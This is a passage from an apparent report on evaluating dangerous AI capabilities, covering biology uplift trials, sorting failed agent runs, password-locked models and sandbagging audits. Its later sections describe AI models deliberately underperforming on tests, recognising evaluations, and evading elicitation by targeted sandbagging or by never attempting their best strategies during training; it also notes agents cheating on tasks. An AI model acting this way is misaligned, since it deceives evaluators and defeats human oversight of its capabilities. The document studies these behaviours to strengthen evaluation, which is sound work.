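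OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet after the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because halving a dataset leaves much to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether. They also compared models that differed mainly in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways.

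Filtering may work differently in models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a way to test these models that includes fine-tuning a filtered model and checking whether it can handle sequences it has not seen.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the models had a search tool. Adding a second safeguard after training helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. An evaluator who tested only fine-tuning, or only a search tool, could therefore conclude that the filter had worked, so she also needs to test the two together.

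## Testing user skill with human trials

In most threat models, a person has to ask the model questions, notice its mistakes and carry out what it suggests. None of the tests described so far includes that person. To measure how much the user's skill matters, an evaluator has to recruit people and compare what they achieve with and without AI.

### Two kinds of skill

Knowledge of the subject lets someone ask a precise question, recognise a wrong answer and do the physical work. Skill at using AI is separate, and includes knowing which model to ask, when to send a photograph, how to check one model against another, and when to trust an answer over one's own guess. A retired virologist who has never used a chatbot knows the subject but has little skill with AI, while many programmers use AI well but know little virology.

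A model's score on a biology test doesn't measure how well a person would do with its help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, the evaluator wrote the prompt, and nobody had to act on the answers. A person working with the same model could do worse than the model alone by asking the wrong question, or better by catching its errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. This design measures uplift and also a synergy ratio, which is the performance of people with the AI divided by the better of the other two results. Suppose novices solve 5% of tasks with ordinary tools, the AI solves 50% alone, and novices with the AI solve 30%. The uplift ratio is 6, but the synergy ratio is 0.6 because novices with the AI solved fewer tasks than the AI did alone.

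Few studies include the AI-alone condition. One exception is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), in which the competition's organisers ran autonomous agents on the same challenges that people attempted with an AI assistant over 24 hours.

### How to run a trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. (An LLM is a large language model.) Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in the summer of 2025. It followed six steps that would suit most subjects:

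1. Recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model. Hong and colleagues took adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods.
2. Assign them at random to AI plus the internet or to the internet alone. An independent statistician did this using a public source of random numbers, so nobody running the trial could steer promising people into one group.
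3. Fix the time and the training. Everyone was offered 39 sessions of four hours and, before the random assignment, took the same four-hour course on using AI. The rules forbade study at home.
4. Choose the endpoints in advance. The trial had one primary endpoint, success at three core tasks, and an easier milestone for each task.
5. Blind the scorers. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected samples under coded names, and staff scored samples from both groups in mixed batches.
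6. Analyse the results as registered, with everyone counted in their original group. If people who found the AI frustrating went home and the evaluator dropped them, the AI group would look better than it was.

Participants can't be blinded, since they know whether they have a chatbot. It's also getting harder to keep the control group from using AI, because search engines now show AI answers by default. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI, though excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

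Blinding is useful when a trial's plan has to change. After the last session, Hong and colleagues cut the yield required for one core task to a fifth. Nobody scoring or analysing the results knew yet who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favour either group.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) shows the limits of a study that skips these steps. It gave one novice an AI agent framework for security work and compared the novice's results with those of 29 people who had entered the previous year's competition. This design is good for observing how someone learns, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from the novice's talent or from practice gained during the study, which lasted almost a year.

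### Making skill a tested condition

A trial with only novices measures how much AI helps novices. To test whether that effect depends on the user's knowledge, the evaluator adds two groups of experts, one with AI and one without.

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

At a 10% threshold, AI is an enabling condition for novices and an amplifying condition for experts. Expertise is also an amplifying condition at that threshold, because it raises the success rate of people with AI from 15% to 60%.

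The 45-point gap between novices and experts with AI is weaker evidence than the gains within each row, because expertise can't be randomly assigned and experts may also be older, more patient or more used to the equipment. Skill at using AI is easier to study. The evaluator could randomly give half of the AI group four hours of training and the other half forty, then measure the effect of the extra training. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying people's familiarity with the model where possible, but Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same course.

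Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, so small groups of them may be unequal from the start. One remedy is to have each expert serve as their own control by doing one task with AI and a matched task without it, with half of the experts starting with AI. The two tasks have to be equally hard, though, and what an expert learns from the AI in the first task may carry over to the second.

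In an early 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial only weakly suggests that knowledgeable users get more out of a model.

### Nine people who finished

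The 153 participants in the laboratory trial were mostly undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first task tested basic measuring skill. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in research. A fifth task was to measure genetic material.

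Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

| Endpoint | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
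| Cell culture, people who kept attending | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The tests were one-sided, so a P of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but in the analysis of everyone assigned, no difference on the last four tasks was significant.

Cell culture provides the strongest evidence of an effect. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues write that AI improved performance on this task, which seems slightly too strong. The significant difference in success rates is one of several comparisons, and it includes only people who attended at least 35 sessions. Excluding the others probably did little to distort the comparison, since 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group left or attended too few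 sessions.

The main comparison depends on nine people. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. In percentage points, the effect could be anything from a loss of about 10 to a gain of about 7. The true completion rate for novices with AI could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so an evaluator with a 10% threshold couldn't tell whether the rate was above or below it.

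Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance, the trial would have needed roughly 400 people per group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two success rates.

Others also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the result to predict it. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

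| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest out for both groups. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

For results that are not significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which the evaluator states the smallest effect that would matter and then checks whether the data rule it out. Their example is a fivefold uplift. The trial would pass at that threshold, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62, but it would fail if the threshold were a doubling. Passing at fivefold would not reassure me much, because five times 6.6% is a third of all novices.

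### Progress short of success

When few people finish, the steps they complete provide more information. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's ability. They estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

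Hong and colleagues also split the four later tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, the exception being the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 of 17.) The 21 results are weaker evidence than they sound because they are far from independent. Someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

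The trial can't show whether an attacker with more than eight weeks would turn that head start into a finished product, or whether the head start would disappear at the hard steps, as it did in DNA assembly.

Its records of how people used AI are evidence about the second kind of skill. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs of the cells or equipment are an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

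People who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture. This is poor evidence that skill with AI doesn't matter, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, and the number of tokens someone uses is a crude measure of their skill.

### The computer-based study

A second study from the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific training outside biology and could program. Most did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

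Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The results varied considerably between tests.

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | Novices without AI 5%, experts 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | Novices without AI 10%, experts 31%, average model alone 41% |
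| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | Experts 33%, best model alone 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | Best model alone 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | Best model alone 21% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 78% | Novices without AI 17% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53% | Novices without AI 58% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with AI matches an expert with the same tools and time. Testing that would have required a group of experts with AI, which the study didn't include.

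On most tests, the best model did better alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, the synergy ratio is about 0.7. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. For these questions, then, a good part of the skill at using AI may be deferring to it, though that would be a mistake wherever the models are usually wrong.

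Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, with a ratio of about 1.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. Some participants also found the questions posted in full online, which could explain the ratio more simply and led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on that test early.

Long-Form Virology showed no gain from AI, probably because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. The human participants were also missing part of the instructions. If the paper is the reason, much of AI's help on such a task comes from finding the right source, and a novice who already has it gains little.

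Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hindered participants, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them. Some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, but the figure would probably be lower if safeguards had often stopped people.

### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so progress in AI can't explain the gap. Chance might explain some of it, because the two studies' intervals overlap, though only barely. The interval from Zhang and colleagues starts at about 2.4 when converted to a ratio of success rates, and the pooled interval from Hong and colleagues ends at 2.6.

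Part of the explanation is surely the usual one, that laboratory work needs trained hands and eyes, which a chatbot can't supply. Hong and colleagues make a version of this argument, but it fits their results badly in one respect. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique. It helped less with DNA assembly, where people had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, which is largely computer work. People with AI ordered their materials sooner, but they got the order right only about as often as everyone else because the models often gave wrong sequences.

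How much AI can improve results also depends on how well the control group does without it. Novices with the internet got about 5% of the written answers right, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the laboratory, 55% of them grew the cells with the help of videos, so AI could not have doubled the success rate.

The endpoints also differ. One correct answer counts as a success in a written test, and a novice can copy it from the model without understanding it. The laboratory trial's main endpoint required three successes, each of which took many steps, so a single bad answer from the model could set a participant back by days.

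User skill also includes skill at using AI. Some of the biology novices in the computer-based study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. They would probably get more out of the same models than undergraduates with four hours of training, though neither study measured this.

A better-matched comparison would give laboratory participants a written test on the tasks they are about to attempt, with and without AI. If AI raised the written scores but not the laboratory results, the evaluator could attribute the gap to difficulty putting knowledge into practice. Until someone runs this comparison, written results, though better for predicting what a novice could plan, are a poor basis for predicting what a novice could make.

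### Where the evidence is thin

By mid-2026, about ten trials of AI's help with dangerous biology had been published, most of them small and done on paper. They used different tasks and safeguards, so their results are hard to combine. In some, participants used the public version of a model and ran into refusals, while in others they used a version that refused less.

Laboratory evidence is especially scarce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt,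 four with o1 and three without it had finished, and tests confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without it.

A difference of one person is no evidence either way. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The team's observations are more useful than this comparison. An earlier version of the AI, which could watch by video, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

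Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the groups will always be small. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. The laboratory trial partly supports both views. Its step-by-step records were more informative than its main result, but attributing the difference between groups to AI requires random assignment and a fair number of people.

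A Los Alamos proposal to give participants working materials at the start of each segment would help with both aims, because those who fail one segment could still attempt the next. In the larger trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus, so early failures reduced the data on the later task. The drawback of supplying materials is that the evaluator would no longer observe anyone completing the whole chain.

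Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, or with people who have some training. The evidence on experts comes from written plans. Anthropic's 2026 testing of Claude Mythos Preview included a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with the internet alone. The gain was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. This is one of the few trials with a 2026 model, and no published laboratory trial has yet given such a model to novices.

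RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a close cyber counterpart to the laboratory trial. In this randomised trial for AISI, 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants were meant to represent attackers below expert level. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

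That result was soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI agents with human performance and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made such attacks far more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Part of the change is that a novice may only have to start an agent, whereas with a chatbot they have to understand its advice and type the commands themselves. Where that is true, the agent's own score becomes a fair guide to what the novice can do. Human trials will probably stay useful for longer in laboratory work, where somebody still has to handle the samples.

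### Novices or experts

Some critics of the laboratory trial think it should have tested experts instead of novices. Experts know what to ask and can tell when a model is wrong, so they should benefit from a new model first. By the time novices succeed in a trial, skilled people may have had dangerous help for years. The critics also note that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which pursued biological weapons and killed people with nerve gas, had members with graduate degrees in science, and that the FBI concluded a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

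The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. The expected number of such people is 300 among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. On these rough figures, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

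The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are guesses. The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to carry out an attack and that people act alone, and it counts attacks without accounting for their size. The factor of 1,500 is also less decisive than it looks, because if novices have practically no chance of success, 300 of them together still pose practically no risk.

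The choice of participants should depend on how much AI changes each group's chances of success. AI can add little for experts who can already do the task, and complete novices may fail whatever help they get. The people with the most to gain could be those in between, such as someone with a biology degree who has never done one of the crucial steps. This is also the group with the least evidence, and an evaluator who could add only one more arm to a trial would probably learn the most by testing them. A trial with novices is still the right choice when the threat model is about novices, as it is for several of the companies' own thresholds.

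### Cost, delay and obsolescence

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a post for METR by one of the trial's authors. That total is within the range of well-known biology benchmarks. The post estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and the author thinks a shortage of staff who can organise such work holds the field back more than a shortage of money does.

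Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is far too short for a trial like this. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result applies to a mixture of models. The result was already six months old when the paper appeared in February 2026.

The author proposes running a trial about twice a year and using cheaper benchmarks for the models released in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. Fitting that formula would take many more trials than exist. Predicting uplift this way is also difficult, since in the two large biology studies, models with similar benchmark scores gave a large uplift in one setting and no clear uplift in the other.

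Forecasts are another stopgap. After seeing the result, the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts imply slow progress, but the same people had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues also note that progress on benchmarks has tended to be faster than forecast.

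Trials with experts will be harder still. Experts are hard to recruit, success at something new is hard to define, and the trials need closer supervision because participants could do real damage with what they learn. The author recommends starting pilots now and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since building them takes months.

Relying on a trial every six months also assumes that the developer can respond to a bad result. If a trial shows that a closed model gives users a large uplift, the company can tighten its filters, although it will have accepted some extra risk until then. It can't do this once a model's weights are public, so the human trial of an open-weight model would have to come before release.

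## Checking whether the tests found the model's limit

Suppose the evaluator has tried tools, large token budgets, fine-tuning and skilled users, and the model still scores below the threshold in every test. She knows that the model can do at least as much as it did in her tests, but somebody else may get it to do more with a better prompt, scaffold or training method.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) explain why it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. They define a model as exhibiting a capability if it does a task well with the prompt in use, and as possessing it if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability. In a translation test, for example, it would be reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in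 a dictionary. To prove that the model lacks the capability, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, but she can only try some of them.

A tester can still gather evidence that she is close to the model's limit. A large hidden ability becomes less likely if the remaining failures have no obvious fix, if more compute has stopped helping, and if a second team can't beat her score. She can also check whether her methods recover an ability that someone has hidden in another model.

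### Reading and sorting the failures

A success rate doesn't show why the other runs failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, and almost all of its messages in those transcripts were refusals, typically entered into the tool for submitting answers. AISI concluded that it couldn't judge whether the model could solve tasks the model had never attempted. Other models gave up by declaring a task impossible or asking the user for help. Two hardly used their reasoning modes, although AISI had set them to "high".

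METR's 2024 guidelines set out a procedure for this kind of reading. The evaluator gives the model basic training in tool use, adds the best available scaffold, then reads the failed runs and sorts them.

| Kind of failure | Description | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would remove it on almost any task | A refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix it, even in the final test |
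| Real | It has no obvious fix | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but leave it in the final test |
| Trade-off | The fix is easy here but might do harm on other tasks | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave whatever remains |

She keeps working on the development tasks until she has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with every other major type of failure. She may stop earlier if she has dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. If a spurious failure occurs in the final test, she can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the faulty step and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

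According to METR, one sign that a model's failure is spurious is that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. Another is that the failure recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, the model might always assume tasks are easier than they are, rather than overestimating the difficulty of some and underestimating that of others.

The boundaries between these categories are still unclear. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but abandoning an approach too easily as a trade-off, and one transcript could fit both descriptions. A company that wanted a low score could call doubtful failures "real" and leave them uncorrected. METR therefore suggests that an outsider check the labels against the transcripts. It also says decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score.

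### Twenty failed runs

In this invented example, the model attempts 25 test tasks once each. It solves 5 and fails 20, so it scores 20%, below the threshold of 30%.

| What went wrong | Runs | Kind | Treatment | Successes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 4 | Spurious | Rerun with a helpful-only version | 2 |
| The command line crashed | 3 | Spurious | Repair it and rerun | 2 |
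| The model submitted an unchecked answer with most of its tokens left | 2 | Spurious | Rerun with a reminder to check | 1 |
| The model used up its tokens checking every step | 3 | Trade-off | Leave, after trying a fix on the development tasks | 0 |
| The model misunderstood the target's software | 5 | Real | Leave | 0 |
| The model lost track of what it had found | 3 | Real | Leave | 0 |

The model now has 10 successes in 25, or 40%, which is above the threshold. If the evaluator had counted the nine spurious failures as successes instead, the score would have been 56%. Also counting the three trade-offs as successes would have raised it to 68%. METR's rules allow all three scores, so a report has to state which option the evaluator chose. The 56% and 68% scores are probably too high, because they are accurate only if the model would have solved every task on which something trivial went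 wrong, and it solved only 5 of the 16 other tasks.

Even the 40% is biased upwards, because only failed runs were repeated, while runs that succeeded by luck still counted as successes. If possible, the evaluator should apply the three fixes and rerun all 25 tasks. With so few tasks, she also can't be sure which side of the threshold the model is on, since 10 successes in 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 59%.

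### METR's later practice

When METR published the guidelines, it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or tested experimentally whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

METR then applied the same sorting to 152 failed runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs. It also took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Each time the agent did this, METR rewound the run, generated several alternative actions and continued with the first one without the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

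METR took this as evidence that better elicitation could overcome a meaningful share of the failures. It is also a reason not to count spurious failures as successes, because six of the ten runs still failed when someone removed the error by hand. Three of those six got stuck repeating the same action. Ten runs with one type of mistake are too few to predict what would happen with the other spurious failures.

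By November 2025, sorting failures was one of several checks. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR then looked for ways this figure could be badly wrong.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | Read failed runs and remove seven faulty tasks | Horizon rises to 3 hours 28 minutes |
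| Unsuitable scaffold | Try OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and one that summarises old messages | Both seemed to do worse |
| Too few tokens | Allow 32 million per attempt | Little gain beyond 5 million |
| Unfair treatment of cheating | Count cheating runs as successes | Horizon rises to about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance | Review 81 transcripts with visible reasoning | No sign of it |

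Removing the faulty tasks raised the earlier GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%. The faulty tasks had therefore made both models look less capable than they were, without distorting the comparison between them.

METR also asked OpenAI to confirm that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR couldn't check either point by reading transcripts, and it had not verified OpenAI's answers independently, so its conclusion partly depends on OpenAI's honesty.

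METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 describes using several kinds of evidence to judge what AI agents inside four large companies could do. METR combined six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they used the agents. It also considered what nobody had observed. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. When several kinds of evidence point to the same weakness, a fault in any one test is less likely to explain it.

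### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

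| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good worked answers | Recovered nearly everything in programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but fell short in explaining errors in code |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Beat the weaker model, but often stayed far below the score with the password |
| Reinforcement learning, with answers marked right or wrong | Recovered most of the ability in programming and explaining errors, but did worse in mathematics |

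A single good example was often enough on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. This is a serious limitation for dangerous tasks, because a model that hides its ability well may never succeed by accident.

More examples couldn't make up for poor ones. Greenblatt and colleagues think this finding weakens what anyone can conclude from tests like Anthropic's, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on an earlier Claude's answers to check for weapons and cyber abilities. The same problem will arise whenever a model becomes better at a task than the people or models that supply the examples.

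The choice of training examples also matters. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, sometimes even when each had a different password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did much less to unlock them. An evaluator should therefore include examples of the task she is worried about, or a very similar one, instead of relying on general examples.

*The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025, used a second kind of model that was harder to unlock. It hid the ability by circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal signals behind particular answers. It then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering didn't. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the second kind. Combining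 techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

If the evaluator had tested her prompts only on multiple-choice questions, she would have trusted them too much. She should test them on tasks that resemble the dangerous task.

Both studies probably underestimate how hard it is to elicit an ability that nobody hid on purpose. A natural failure to show an ability may depend on the context in complicated ways, not just on whether the prompt contains a password. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock. Password-locked models also test only for abilities that some prompt could bring out, so evaluators can't use them to measure what better tools would add.

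### Models that recognise a test

A model might also hold back because it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this "sandbagging". Developers could cause it deliberately, to get a dangerous model past an evaluator, or by accident, through training that hides an ability instead of removing it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they saw a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse a second team that had to find the two sandbaggers.

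The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagger they had missed but still misclassified the three normal models.

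Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. One correct example of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so the investigators couldn't treat a rise as proof of sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can report the score after training without determining whether the model had been sandbagging.

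Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging might be harder to remove. Their two sandbaggers were versions of the same original model, both trained to underperform. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might leave evidence in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the evaluator's methods.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when text in the prompt was designed to make them more aware of being evaluated. It recommends testing models with a range of prompts instead of one fixed prompt.

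*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. A model has instructions to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability evaluations, and it answers harmless questions with or without a note presenting them as part of such an evaluation. An evaluator could leave out the instructions and run the same comparison to check whether the model sandbags without being told to. If the score fell when the note was present, she would have reason to distrust her other results, but if it didn't, the model might still be holding back in both conditions.

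There is less evidence that released models sandbag without being prompted to. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell that it was being tested, but found no sign of sandbagging in its reasoning. However, only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from METR's AI research tasks, and the monitor that screened them had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. At that detection rate, finding no sandbagging in 31 runs would be compatible with it occurring in up to about 12% of such runs.

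### When elicitation puts a ceiling on risk

Better elicitation raises the lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer deciding whether the model is safe wants an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets out what would have to be true for a test to provide one. The paper separates what people might do with a model from what the model might do in use that it didn't do in the test.

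One check on user skill is whether the testers are more capable than the attackers they represent. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to use the model. But the contractors can't match everyone who works on openly released models. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test as attackers' methods improve, as long as the weights are secure on its servers.

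For the model's own behaviour, a developer can use either of two methods, and each depends on several premises.

| Method | Premises |
|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. Helpful-only training removes most of them. The rest are unlikely. |
| Fine-tuning on the dangerous task | A model that underperforms on the test tasks would also do so on the training tasks. The training penalises underperformance. Penalising it removes it. |

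Prompting takes less work, because the developer can test many abilities with one helpful-only model. Helpful-only training could plausibly remove a general reluctance to do harm, since that reluctance would show up during the training. It is much less likely to remove sandbagging that is limited to a few important tasks. Taylor and colleagues found that training against refusals did not remove the hidden underperformance in their models, so a helpful-only model may answer every question and still underperform on purpose.

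The developer therefore has to argue that targeted sandbagging is unlikely. It could show that the model can't work out how to sandbag this way, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, as models usually do. Sandbagging on a few tasks might leave a noticeable dip in scores, while sandbagging on many would give the developer more chances to train it away. But this argument is weak for unfamiliar abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

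Redwood Research wrote that it didn't think the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. Developers can no longer safely assume this of current models without new evidence. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, though this isn't evidence that it sandbagged.

Fine-tuning doesn't require the developer to assume that sandbagging is unlikely, but it can miss sandbagging when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the developer will have trained only on tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging.

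The second premise requires examples as good as the model's best work, or grading that rewards that work. People may not be able to provide either if the model is better than they are or works differently. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents used the scoring function about eight times as often as people did, so training them to copy people might make them worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but a model could stop training from reinforcing its best strategies by never trying them. Redwood Research thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategies to try and checking that it does.

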